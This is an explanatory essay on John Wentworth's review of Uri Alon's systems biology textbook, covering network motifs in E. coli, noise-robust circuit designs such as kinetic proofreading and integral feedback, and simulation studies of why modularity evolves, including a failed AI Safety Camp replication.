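# Wentworth's review of Alon's "Design Principles of Biological Circuits" and whether evolved systems can be understood

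## What the review argues about evolved systems

*Book Review* (2019) is an essay by John Wentworth, who writes as johnswentworth on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It reviews the second edition of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon on systems biology, the study of how the molecules in a cell work together as circuits. Wentworth uses the textbook to ask whether people should expect to find structure they can understand in organisms, since evolution selects organisms for surviving and reproducing, not for being easy to understand. He thinks they should, and his evidence comes from cells.

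Wentworth begins with a talk he had heard almost ten years earlier by a synthetic biologist (someone who engineers new functions into living cells). The speaker had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a computer search that mutates, recombines and selects candidate designs over many generations. He showed a printout to a colleague in the electrical engineering department and asked what the circuit did. The colleague refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". Wentworth grants that the colleague had a point, since the circuit was an opaque mess. The speaker thought biology had the same problem. He argued that random mutations connect things without any logic, so biologists can take an organism apart, look at the pieces and simulate the whole, but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

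Wentworth thought the speaker was the bioengineer Drew Endy, but was not certain. Endy has said similar things publicly, including in a talk that Stewart Brand summarised in *Massively collaborative synthetic biology*. Endy called natural genomes nearly impossible to figure out because they evolved rather than being designed: "Everything is context dependent, tangled, and often unique." His example of the cost was the malaria drug artemisinin, for which a biological production method took $25 million to develop. In *Foundations for engineering biology*, Endy (2005) had also described the ability to engineer biological systems that behave as expected as "quite limited". This pessimism came from people who were trying to build things out of cells and finding it slow and expensive.

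Wentworth used to share this view, arguing that there was no reason to expect intelligible structure in organisms, deep neural networks (the trained programs behind most current AI), or anything else that nobody had designed to be understood. He changed his mind over the years after the talk, and names Alon's book as one major reason.

### Alon's textbook

Alon is a professor of systems biology at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. His *An Introduction to Systems Biology* has three parts, with six chapters on recurring circuit patterns, six on robustness (how a circuit keeps working while the numbers of molecules in the cell vary) and three on optimality. Nigel Goldenfeld reviewed the first edition for Physics Today in 2007 and liked that it emphasized quantitative models over nomenclature and essentials over exhaustive lists.

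Alon's thesis, stated on the first page of the introduction, is that biological circuits are far from haphazard because they evolved to perform functions. Evolution tinkers at random, yet it "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". Alon says outright that cells did not evolve to be comprehensible, but he rejects the conclusion that the synthetic biologist drew from this.

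Wentworth covers twelve of the book's fifteen chapters. He omits the last three, on optimal gene circuits, trade-offs between several objectives, and modularity, because they deal more with evolution than with mechanism. He therefore doesn't argue in the review that evolution produces modular systems, meaning systems whose parts have many internal connections and few connections to each other. He made that argument in a companion post, "Evolution of Modularity", on 14 November 2019, nine days after the review.

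### Transcription factors, networks and motifs

The genes that matter here are stretches of DNA that carry instructions for making proteins. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4,500 proteins, most of which work together in chemical pathways that each do a specific job. The cell needs different pathways in different surroundings. For example, *E. coli* makes its machinery for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose, the better fuel, is scarce.

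A transcription factor is a protein that senses a particular condition and turns the transcription of certain genes up or down. *E. coli* has about 300 of them. One is highly active during starvation, another when DNA is damaged, and each triggers production of the proteins that deal with its condition. In *Book Review*, Wentworth treats the 300 activity levels together as the cell's model of its environment. This model summarizes very many possible situations in 300 numbers, which control some 4,500 genes.

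Transcription factors also regulate the genes for other transcription factors, which lets the cell process information. If X and Y each block transcription of Z, then Z is abundant only when both are scarce, which is the logical operation NOR. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone, so in principle a cell could contain logic of any complexity, including feedback loops.

Biologists draw these relations as a transcription network, a map in which each node is a gene and each arrow runs from a transcription factor to a gene it regulates. Mutations can easily make any factor regulate any other, so if nothing else shaped the map, its arrows ought to look random. Wentworth's argument starts with network motifs, which are small connection patterns that occur far more often in the real map than in comparable random ones.

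### Two lines of argument

Real networks repeat a few patterns. In the *E. coli* map that Alon analyses, 40 transcription factors regulate their own genes, where a random network would have about one. Other patterns recur in a similar way. Repetition makes a network easier to understand, because a biologist who has worked out what a pattern does in one place has a good first guess about what it does elsewhere. But counting a pattern does not reveal its function. For that, Wentworth relies on Alon, who works through the chemistry of each pattern and finds uses for it, such as tuning how fast a gene responds or filtering a signal.

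Wentworth also argues that robust function "forces the use of a handful of understandable structures". Molecules in a cell jostle at random and their numbers fluctuate, so a circuit that works only at exact concentrations is of little use. He lists several jobs that only a small subset of possible designs can do reliably under these conditions, including recognising the right molecule, passing a signal into the cell and laying out body parts in an embryo. Organisms use these designs because selection favours circuits that function. If few designs do, selection will tend to end up at one of them, whatever route the mutations took. Someone who derives the workable designs on paper then has a good chance of recognising what is in the cell.

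Showing that only a handful of designs can do a job does not show that those designs are understandable, since the only circuit that works could be hopelessly intricate. Wentworth's evidence that the designs are understandable is that Alon examined and explained them. Engineers already knew at least one of them, integral feedback, from control theory. This is decent evidence for the jobs covered in the book, but weaker evidence for jobs that nobody has analysed.

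Wentworth ends by warning that a system nobody understands looks like random noise, whether or not it has structure. For example, cells contain receptors that both switch on and switch off the same signalling molecule, which seems wasteful until someone works out that this cancels the effect of having too many or too few receptors. The warning also applies to the engineer in the anecdote, who never tried to analyse the circuit. But Wentworth does not return to that circuit, so the review does not show whether it was as opaque as it looked.

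### Function, non-randomness and understanding

A commenter on LessWrong complained that the review conflated the claim that biological systems have purpose with the claim that people can understand them with enough effort. Wentworth replied by citing the statistical evidence, which bears on a third claim that is easily confused with the other two: that the structure of organisms is not random.

- **Parts have a function.** The commenter pointed out that this is what one would expect even if biology were a mess. Variation is random, but what lasts is mostly what is useful, and a tangle can be useful all the way through.
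- **Structure is not random.** The motif counts bear on this directly. Another commenter objected that it misses the original worry, because spaghetti code isn't random either. Programmers use the term for code whose parts depend on each other in so many ways that nobody can follow one part alone.
- **People can understand it.** Here "understand" means finding structure in the system and using it to explain how the system works.

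Wentworth said he meant the claim about understanding. Function matters to him mainly as a precondition for understanding and a possible route to it. The statistics matter because they describe repeated circuit designs, which are departures from randomness that people can see and understand.

The commenter's complaint about the text is fair, because Wentworth's stated takeaway from the chapters on molecular recognition and signalling, that a wasteful-looking system may not be wasteful, is about function. Wentworth replied that those chapters aim at human understanding of the mechanisms. This seems right, since they explain step by step why the odd-looking designs work. The objection about interdependence is harder to answer. Motif counts show that small pieces recur, but not how far a biologist can understand one piece without knowing what the rest of the cell is doing.

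A reader with a background in reverse engineering thought the claim that evolved systems can be understood was trivial. He wrote that a clever person with enough time can work out almost any mechanism, and that confusion is a fact about the confused person. He had never doubted that biology was understandable in principle, but he expected it to be harder to understand than a machine that engineers had designed to be easy to understand.

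Wentworth answered that the claim could have been false, and that he had once argued against it himself. He illustrates this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Most possible outputs have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 10, that is less than one in a thousand. If the shortest program describing an organism's behaviour were too long to fit in a human brain, nobody could understand the organism in that sense. A long book might hold the program, but it would read as thousands of pages of noise, because any pattern a reader could use would have made a shorter book possible.

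Wentworth called this version of the argument simple and not particularly useful, and it has an obvious gap, because a system with a short description can still be hard to understand. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks like noise to anyone who doesn't have the program. Wentworth cites such generators as systems that there are theoretical reasons to consider opaque. The argument still answers the charge of triviality, since it describes a way the world could have been in which effort would not have been enough to understand evolved systems.

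The same reader suspected that the real claim was about a particular type of structure. Wentworth said that neither he nor Alon was claiming that. He believed that such systems do have a particular kind of structure, but he did not know what it was.

Another commenter, Ofer, raised a selection effect. Textbooks cover the mechanisms that researchers understand and omit those they don't, so a book full of clear examples may be weak evidence about the rest of biology. Goldenfeld praised the same selectivity as concentrating on essentials. Ofer's example of an omitted mechanism was whatever in John von Neumann's brain allowed him to found the field of cellular automata. That mechanism also evolved, but it operates at a much higher level than a bacterial gene circuit.

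Wentworth called this a natural argument and made three points in reply. First, systems opaque to humans certainly exist, as cryptography suggests. Second, people can prove that a system is not opaque by understanding it, but failing to understand it is only evidence of opacity, whose strength depends on who tried and how hard. Third, he had himself declared many systems in several fields intractably opaque and had turned out to be wrong about most of them. He concluded that the book supports starting with a low expectation that a system is opaque, and that the main evidence about any particular system is whether people have tried to understand it and failed.

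This position is more modest than the review's tone suggests. The last consideration is one person's memory of his own mistakes, and Wentworth conceded that all three were general arguments, not based on examining the inside of any system. He felt that biological circuits differ visibly from things like number generators, but had no formal account of the difference. Ofer's objection does little to weaken the claim that cells contain understandable structure, because a handful of well-explained circuits is enough to establish that. It is a much stronger objection to generalizing from Alon's chapters to all evolved systems.

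### Reception

A LessWrong moderator curated the review, which recommends it to all the site's readers, and wrote of being "really shocked" by the level of principle in biological systems. Alon tweeted that it was "a beautiful and insightful review". The publisher, Routledge, now promotes the textbook on its website with Wentworth's sentence calling the book "the ideal counterargument to the idea that organisms are inherently human-opaque", credited to LessWrong.com.

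In the forum's 2019 Review, a retrospective vote on that year's posts, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The moderators gave more weight to the votes of the 61 voters with the highest standing on the site, who ranked the review 60th and "Evolution of Modularity" 62nd. The moderators still included both posts in the modularity part of their collection of the best writing of 2019. Readers who spoke in favor of the review during the vote were mostly thinking about machine learning. One had linked to it many times over the previous year in discussions of whether training, like evolution, produces understandable algorithms.

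## Recurring patterns and robust designs in living cells

### Counting patterns in the *E. coli* map

Wentworth's statistical evidence comes from a map of the *E. coli* transcription network with 424 nodes and 519 arrows. Each node is an operon, a group of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into RNA together. Alon compares this map with the simplest null model, a random network in which every arrow is equally likely to run from any node to any node.

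If the arrows were placed at random among the 424 genes, each would have one chance in 424 of ending where it started, so 519 arrows should give 519/424 ≈ 1.2 genes that regulate themselves. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the mean, here 1.1. The real network has 40 self-regulating genes. The University of Helsinki's *Lecture 5* (2009), a set of slides on this chapter of Alon's book, puts that at about 35 standard deviations above the expected number.

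In 34 of the 40 cases the protein represses its own gene, which, according to the slides, lets the cell reach the protein's final level faster. The gene can start at a high rate of production and shut itself off once enough protein has accumulated. A gene without self-repression has to produce slowly throughout to settle at the same level. In the slides' example, self-repression cuts the time to reach half the final level from one cell generation to 0.21 generations.

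A feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Z both directly and through Y, needs three arrows. There are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, and in a random network each arrow exists with probability 519/424². The expected number of loops is therefore (519/424)³, or 1.7 if 519/424 is rounded to 1.2 before cubing. Alon gives 1.7 ± 1.3 for the random network and 42 for the real one.

This null model exaggerates the excess of feed-forward loops. Arrows can start only from transcription factors, and the map contains 116 of them. Restricting X and Y to those 116 raises the expected number of feed-forward loops to 519³/(116 × 424²) ≈ 6.7. The expected amount of self-regulation doesn't change, because an arrow still has one chance in 424 of pointing back to its source.

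*Network Motifs* (Milo 2002), which Alon co-wrote, used a stricter comparison, with random networks in which every node keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows. It reports 40 loops in *E. coli* against 7 ± 3 in the random networks. The loops are then less than six times as common as in the random networks, rather than about 25 times, but the excess is still some ten standard deviations. Of the 13 possible three-node patterns, only this loop was significantly overrepresented in both *E. coli* and yeast. Of the 199 four-node patterns, the only one overrepresented in both was the "bi-fan", in which two transcription factors both regulate the same two genes.

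However, the loops are not independent, so evolution did not arrive at the pattern 42 separate times. *The 42 feed forward loops in the E. coli transcriptional regulatory network* lists them by regulator, and many share the same X and Y. The arrow from the gene fnr to the gene arcA completes seven loops, and the arrow from flhDC to fliAZY completes five.

### How a feed-forward loop ignores short signals

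Alon's best-known explanation for the loop applies when X and Y are both activators and Z needs both of them. Suppose a signal switches X on at time zero. Y then builds up towards its steady level Yₛ as Y(t) = Yₛ(1 − e^(−αt)), where α is the rate at which the cell loses Y through breakdown and growth. Z stays off until Y reaches some threshold K, which takes

T = (1/α) ln[Yₛ/(Yₛ − K)].

If K is half of Yₛ, then T = ln 2/α, which is one half-life of Y. For a stable protein in a growing bacterium, that half-life is one cell generation, because growth alone halves the concentration in that time. If K is 90% of Yₛ, T is 3.3 half-lives. A signal shorter than T produces no Z. When a longer signal ends, production of Z stops immediately, because one of its two required inputs is gone.

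Alon's laboratory observed this behaviour in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. After the cell's chemical signal for glucose shortage appeared, these genes turned on about 20 minutes later than a comparable system without the loop. They turned off without such a delay when the signal disappeared. False signals about as long as this delay occur naturally when the bacterium moves between growth conditions.

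The same arrows can also have the opposite effect. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, Z starts immediately but continues for a while after X stops. The genes for the flagellum, the rotating tail with which *E. coli* swims, work roughly like this. They stay on for about an hour after the signal ends, which is about how long the cell takes to build a flagellum. The five loops that run through flhDC and fliAZY are of this kind, so the filtering explanation does not fit them. To know what a loop does, a biologist has to measure how its two inputs combine, which the map does not show.

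### Whether selection explains the frequent patterns

A pattern's frequency is evidence of a useful function only if mutation alone would not have made it as common. Some biologists think mutation and gene duplication explain much of why these patterns appear more often in cells than in random networks.

Ward and Thornton (2007), in *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity*, studied yeast, whose ancestor duplicated its whole genome around 100 million years ago. A duplicated transcription factor at first binds the same targets as the original, so the pair forms many bi-fans. Ward and Thornton traced almost a fifth of the bi-fans in their main groups to the genome duplication. Once two factors share many targets, a single new arrow between them turns every shared target into a feed-forward loop. Such pairs accounted for 1,773 loops, or 61% of the yeast total, compared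 with 36 expected by chance. But the loops remained overrepresented when they shuffled only the arrows between regulators and kept the shared targets fixed. They concluded that duplication and selection for new connections had both contributed.

In *E. coli*, the position of genes on the chromosome also affects how feed-forward loops form. A transcription factor's gene often lies next to a gene that it regulates, and the two share the DNA between them. If another factor starts to bind there, it may regulate both genes and complete a loop in one step. Camas and Poyatos (2008), in *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?*, tested this and other neutral explanations on a fuller map with 232 feed-forward loops. The number of loops between factors with many targets was mostly what would be expected in a random network with the same numbers of connections.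 Factors with few targets formed more loops than expected, and neither gene position nor duplication fully explained the excess.

Many of the unexplained loops combine CRP, a general factor that is active when glucose is short, with a factor that senses one particular sugar. The two factors together control several ways of importing or digesting that sugar. Camas and Poyatos considered these loops, including the arabinose system, adaptive. They concluded that a small subset of each motif produces the statistical excess. Their conclusion weakens the inference from the total count but does not undermine the best-tested example.

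Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, propose a different role for selection. Each of the loop's three arrows can activate or repress, which gives eight types, and two of these make up 80% of the loops in *E. coli*. Widder and colleagues modelled six shapes of response and found that most types could produce all six. They suggest that some types are more common because mutations can easily switch them from one function to another. Their predicted frequencies correlate with the real ones at 0.91 in *E. coli* and 0.94 in yeast.

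That fit depends heavily on one step in the formula. The formula ranks types higher if they are neither very specialized nor very flexible. It uses a statistic that can be positive or negative, but takes its absolute value before measuring how far a type is from the middle. If the sign were kept, one of the two common types would rank third from the bottom. The finding that one wiring pattern can serve many functions does not depend on this formula.

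Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019) tested the filtering explanation in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology* by simulating evolution with and without selection for filtering. Mutations in their model changed binding sites and production rates, and duplicated or deleted genes. Molecule numbers fluctuated at random, with rates taken mostly from yeast. The cell benefited from making a certain protein in an environment with a lasting signal, but making it was harmful in a second environment, where the signal lasted only ten minutes.

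They also ran three control conditions: no selection, selection without false signals, and selection in which responding to a false signal did no harm. Feed-forward loops that needed both inputs evolved often in the successful runs under selection for filtering, and much less often in all three controls. When Xiong and colleagues added a binding site that let one input act alone, the networks responded to false signals and lost fitness overall. The controls had the same kinds of mutation, so mutation alone does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that selection for filtering can produce the loop, though not that it produced the loops in *E. coli*.

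When the signal could reach the final gene only through other transcription factors, many networks instead evolved a four-gene "diamond", in which the signal activates two factors and the final gene needs both. One factor builds up faster than the other, so the diamond combines a fast path with a slow one, as the feed-forward loop does. When the only noise came from inside the cell, the diamond evolved but the feed-forward loop did not.

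Diamonds are not unusually common in the known transcription networks of bacteria or yeast. Xiong and colleagues suggest that real diamonds may include other kinds of interaction, which transcription maps omit.

### What the maps leave out

A commenter on the review objected more broadly that the map contains only the connections biologists have detected, and that feedback loops and complicated connections are harder to detect than simple ones. The network may therefore look simpler than it is.

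Wentworth observes that, apart from self-regulation, bacterial networks contain almost no feedback loops, while random networks often do. The early *E. coli* data contained none. But more than 80% of random networks also had none when each node kept the number of arrows it had in the real network, so the absence of loops is weak evidence. *E. coli* also has many feedback loops that run through interactions between finished proteins, which a map of transcription leaves out by definition.

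Alon's group randomly removed or rearranged a quarter of the connections and found that the main patterns stayed significant. This is reassuring about random errors, but it does not address the commenter's point, because a bias against complicated connections is not random.

Fuller maps help only if researchers recalculate the null model. One later *E. coli* map has 1,565 genes and 3,758 arrows, or 2.4 arrows per gene, twice the ratio in Alon's map. In the simplest null model, the expected number of feed-forward loops grows with the cube of this ratio, from 1.7 to about 14. A higher raw count would therefore not show that the loops are still more common than expected. The analysis by Camas and Poyatos is more informative because it includes a new comparison, in which the excess remains for only some of the transcription factors.

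### Designs that work despite noise

Wentworth's other evidence concerns jobs that few designs can do reliably, such as recognising the right molecule. Ribosomes, which build proteins from RNA instructions, must pick the correct building block from several similar ones. The correct one binds only slightly more tightly. According to *Many will enter, few will win*, differences in binding alone would give an error rate above 5%. To make a protein of 300 building blocks without a mistake even half the time, the ribosome needs an error rate below 0.2%.

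Kinetic proofreading closes this gap by giving wrong molecules another chance to fall off. In Wentworth's example, 1% of the bound molecules are wrong. Suppose this is because wrong molecules fall off 100 times as fast as right ones. After a molecule binds, the ribosome uses energy in a reaction that marks it, and some time passes before the next step. A molecule that falls off during that time loses its mark and has to start again.

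If the next step happens at rate m and a molecule falls off at rate k, the molecule stays attached until the next step with probability m/(m + k). When m is very small, a wrong molecule is only a hundredth as likely to stay attached as a right one, so the error falls from 1% to 0.01%. This is the best that one such added step can do, but most of the right molecules fall off too. If the wait is short enough for half of the right ones to stay attached, the error is about 0.02%. More steps can reduce it further. The process needs energy to make the marking irreversible, and without it the error would return to 1%.

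In the double-acting design that Wentworth describes, receptors switch a signalling molecule both on and off, so chance variation in the number of receptors does not affect the steady-state fraction of molecules that are on. Suppose R receptors switch the molecule on at rate a and off at rate b, and P of the T molecules are on. At steady state aR(T − P) = bRP, so R cancels and P/T = a/(a + b). The cell still detects the outside signal because a and b depend on whether the receptors have bound it. If the receptors only switched the molecule on, a cell with 20% more of them would register a signal 20% too strong.

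Integral feedback, the design that engineers already knew, lets a system respond to a change and then return exactly to its baseline. Call the output X, its baseline X\*, and let a second quantity M repress X. If M changes in proportion to the error,

dM/dt = c(X − X\*),

then M can stop changing only when X = X\*. A stronger input raises X at first, M then grows for as long as X is too high, and the extra repression brings X back down. The constant c affects how quickly this happens but not where X ends up. Wentworth explains this correctly in words, but the formula in the review has X\* − X, the opposite sign. With that sign, a high X would reduce its own repression and move further from the baseline.

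This result holds only if nothing else changes M. If M also decays at a rate g, X settles at X\* + gM/c instead of returning exactly to X\*.

Wentworth's example from the human body is blood glucose, which returns to about 5 mM after lasting changes in diet or exercise. Here M is the number of beta cells, the pancreatic cells that make insulin. They slowly multiply when glucose is too high and die off when it is too low. A mutant cell that senses more glucose than is present would therefore keep multiplying, but beta cells die when they detect extremely high glucose, which removes most such mutants. If glucose really is that high, healthy cells die too, insulin falls and glucose rises further. Wentworth identifies this runaway process with type 2 diabetes. Being able to explain both the normal behaviour and a way it fails is good evidence that biologists understand the mechanism.

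### How few designs work

It is harder to show that these are nearly the only designs that work. Wentworth's most direct evidence is a computer search on how embryos lay out body parts. In the basic case, one group of cells releases a signal that spreads into its neighbours, and each neighbour's fate depends on how much signal it receives. If the signal falls off exponentially with decay length L, doubling its production moves the boundary between two fates by L ln 2, or about 0.7 L. An embryo that depended on this mechanism could have one rib too wide and the next gap too narrow.

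The researchers searched for biologically plausible systems that kept the boundary in place. Only a few tiny regions of the parameter space worked, and all of them used a similar mechanism. Wentworth does not explain the mechanism because the mathematics is hard, and does not name the researchers or say how many systems they tried. A parameter search can show that most settings of a model fail, but it covers only the interactions its designers included, so other models might contain further solutions.

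At least one other design achieves exact adaptation. It is a feed-forward loop in which X activates both Z and Y, and Y represses Z. Y settles at a level proportional to X, and Z is produced at a rate proportional to X/Y. A rise in X raises Z at first, but Z returns to its old level once Y catches up. This design is more delicate than integral feedback because the repression has to be inversely proportional to Y, which is possible in real genes only over a limited range.

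Several circuits can filter out short signals. Besides the feed-forward loop and the diamond, Xiong and colleagues mention experiments in which a simple two-step chain did so. They also describe an earlier simulation in which the signal switched off a repressor, although that model did not account for the resources needed to make the repressor all the time.

Several circuits can do the same job, which weakens the idea that someone who knows the job can predict the wiring. It doesn't weaken the claim that people can understand cells, because all of these circuits are small enough to explain. The feed-forward loop and the diamond have different arrows but rely on the same principle, that a response should wait until a signal has arrived by both a fast path and a slow one. Someone who knows the job is more likely to predict a principle like this than a particular circuit.

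### Mechanisms that nobody has explained

Ofer's objection that textbooks omit what researchers don't understand applies mainly to the worked designs. Alon could include proofreading and integral feedback because people had explained them. The objection applies less to the motif counts, because Milo's program counted every three- and four-node pattern, whether or not anyone knew what the pattern did.

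The clear examples leave out the dense regions of the *E. coli* map, where many transcription factors jointly regulate many genes. More than 70% of the map's operons connect to these regions. Alon wrote in 2007 that to understand them, biologists would need to know not only the arrows but also how each gene combines its inputs, which they did not know for most genes in any organism. He also expected them to find more complicated cases, in which a motif's behaviour depends much more on the surrounding network than it had in the examples studied by then.

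Wentworth's reply that an unexplained system may still be understandable applies to these dense regions as Alon described them in 2007. Biologists had not yet made the measurements needed to explain them, so nobody had tried and failed to explain a complete set of data.

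## Experiments and data on why modularity evolves

The complaint about spaghetti code applies less to a modular system, where each part has few connections to the others and a biologist can explain most parts separately.

Wentworth's companion post, *Evolution of Modularity*, starts from the observation that organisms are modular at many scales. Pieces of proteins keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. Bacteria follow different chemicals when biologists swap their receptors, and changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Genetic algorithms, however, usually produce designs that aren't modular, like those the electrical engineer refused to analyse. Wentworth asks what real evolution has that these programs lack.

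### Measuring modularity

Most of the research uses a score called Q. An algorithm divides the nodes of a network into modules, and Q compares the share of connections that lie inside modules with the share expected by chance. Suppose the network has L connections, module s has lₛ connections inside it, and the nodes of that module have dₛ connection ends in total. Then

Q = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²],

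and the algorithm looks for the division that makes Q as large as possible. If a network has two equal halves and a tenth of its connections run between them, each half contains 45% of the connections and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. With no connections between the halves, Q would be 0.5.

Raw scores are hard to compare between networks, because a search for the best division finds some apparent modules even in a random network. Nadav Kashtan and Alon therefore normalised the score:

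Qm = (Q − Qrand)/(Qmax − Qrand).

Qrand is the average score of random networks in which each node keeps its number of connections, and Qmax is the highest score possible. A Qm of 0 means a network is no more modular than a random one, and a Qm of 1 means it is as modular as possible.

Both scores are based on counts of connections, without accounting for what passes along them. Two connections can cancel each other out, making the parts they join more independent than the score indicates.

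### Goals that keep changing

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed an answer to Wentworth's puzzle. Genetic algorithms normally select for one fixed goal, whereas organisms face goals that change but keep many of the same sub-goals. An animal that moves to a new habitat may need to digest different food, but it still breathes the same way. They called such goals "modularly varying" and tested the idea by evolving logic circuits and small neural networks.

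The circuits consisted of NAND gates, whose output is false only when both inputs are true. One goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under this fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit that did not divide into modules. One example had ten gates. In the other condition, the goal switched every 20 generations between this function and the same function with OR in place of AND. The circuits then evolved one module for each XOR and a third that combined their results. The example of this modular design was slightly larger, with 11 gates, but only a few connections had to change when the goal switched.

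The neural networks had to recognise patterns on a "retina" four pixels wide and two high. One goal was to report whether there were objects on both the left and the right, and the other was to report whether there was an object on either side. When the goal was fixed as "left and right", the networks were not modular. When the goal alternated between the two, they evolved a separate module for each side and a small final part that combined the answers. Alternating the goal also produced many bi-fans and diamonds, which are small recurring patterns.

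Switching goals also made evolution faster. In simulations with logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under a fixed goal. A goal ten times as hard by this measure would therefore take only about twice as long to reach when goals varied. Switching between unrelated goals usually produced neither modules nor a speed-up. A population that started with modular circuits lost them under a fixed goal, because many more mutations add a useful connection between modules than remove one.

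*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains these results with a system simple enough to solve by hand. The system turns two inputs into two outputs. One goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and the other is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). Let a and b be the strengths with which the first output depends on the first and second inputs. The first goal requires a + b = 1 and the second requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1, b = 0 satisfies both, so the first output doesn't depend on the second input. By the same reasoning, the second output doesn't depend on the first input, which makes the solution modular.

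Under the first goal alone, any values with a + b = 1 would work. The model also applies a small penalty, ε(a² + b²), to strong connections. This penalty is smallest at a = b = ½, where it is half that of the modular solution, so a fixed goal leads away from modularity, though slowly. The system soon evolves to some point on the line a + b = 1, but then only the small penalty on connections moves it further, which takes a time proportional to 1/ε. If the two goals alternate quickly enough for their effects to average out, the penalty for wrong outputs becomes (a − 1)² + b², which draws the system straight towards the modular solution from any direction.

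In this version one network satisfies both goals, so it doesn't have to change when the goal switches. This shows how several goals together can single out a modular design that none of them would favour alone. It does not capture the other advantage of modularity in the circuit experiment, which was that a modular circuit could be rewired easily.

### A failed replication

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research, tried to repeat the retina experiment. Wentworth mentored the project, which the team described in a series of posts called *Selection Theorems*. Their networks were non-modular under both the fixed goal and the alternating goals, even when the team changed the mutation rate, population size and selection strategy.

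The team said "mostly failed" because their replication was not exact. Kashtan and Alon had bred their networks in separate groups and copied the 50 best networks from each group to the others every ten generations. The team chose parents more simply. They argued that an effect as general as the one claimed should survive such changes, which is reasonable if the effect is meant to explain modularity throughout biology. They had not tried the logic circuits. In a later post they asked for someone to try them, and said that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it.

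They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks fine-tuned to that one switch. A modular network adapts fairly well to many changes, but some non-modular network may by chance need even fewer mutations to turn "and" into "or". If so, evolution should favour modules when the sub-goals stay the same but no combination of them comes up twice, which they planned to test. They also acknowledged that their program might be unable to find modular solutions at all.

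Earlier work gives some reason to take the duller possibility seriously. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson used the same retina task with their own selection algorithm. Alternating goals did make their networks modular, though the effect was strong only when the goals changed often enough. Repeated switching between two goals therefore does not always produce fine-tuned, non-modular networks. *Facilitated Variation*, a 2008 paper from Alon's group, also argues that evolution under varying goals can generalise to new environments, which would be surprising if the circuits were adapted only to the switches they evolved under. The failed replication still suggests that the effect depends on details of the simulation that nobody has identified.

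### Connection cost

Clune and colleagues were mainly testing a different explanation. Connections take resources to build and maintain, and signals take time to travel along them. If selection favours networks that need less of both, modularity could appear as a by-product, even in an environment that never changes.

They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the fixed "left and right" goal, with 50 runs per condition. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance mattered more, because connection cost was included in only 25% of comparisons between networks.

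| Result | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

The adaptation times come from additional runs starting with networks that already performed perfectly. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results. Networks did not become modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, so the modularity came from selection for lower connection cost. A search through possible networks found ones that performed perfectly at nearly every combination of connection cost and modularity, but those with the lowest cost were modular. This explains why selection for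 performance alone does not favor modular designs.

Penalising connections favours modules in Clune's model but worked against them in the solvable model of Kashtan and colleagues. Kashtan's model penalises the squares of connection strengths, so two weak connections incur a smaller penalty than one strong one, which spreads influence across the network. Clune's penalty depends on the number and length of connections, whatever their strength, so removing connections reduces it. "Connection cost" explains modularity only if the penalties in real systems are more like Clune's.

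In a comment under his post, Wentworth gave two reasons to doubt that connection cost is the main cause of modularity in biology. First, if connection cost were a tight constraint, organisms should spend a large share of their resources on connections. He thinks this is plausible for the human brain but not for most organisms, since a bacterium needs few copies of its signalling molecules and making them takes few resources. Second, he thought the mechanism needs a delicate balance between the cost and benefit of connections, whereas modularity is found in practically all organisms.

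The simulations count against his point about balance. The results held when the cost counted in every comparison instead of a quarter of them. This may be partly because the algorithm keeps networks with many different trade-offs between performance and cost, whereas an organism's costs and benefits all affect how many offspring it leaves. His point about resources is stronger, but connections can be limited in ways that don't use up resources. Clune and colleagues suggested, for example, that the DNA next to a gene has room for only so many transcription factors, and that extra steps could delay an urgent response. They had no direct evidence for such limits in gene networks and called for more work on them. Their best evidence of selection against costly connections came from blood vessels and nervous systems.

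Networks evolved with both a connection cost and varying goals were more modular than networks evolved with either alone. Clune and colleagues suggest that the cost may create the first modules, which selection for adaptability can then strengthen. This would solve a problem with the varying-goals explanation, since modules cannot speed up adaptation before they exist.

### Other routes to modules

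Some parts of organisms are modular even though nothing in their environment obviously varies. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives the example of the genes that lay out a fly's segments. These genes form a robust module in many insects, but the demands on a fly's segments seem unlikely to still be changing.

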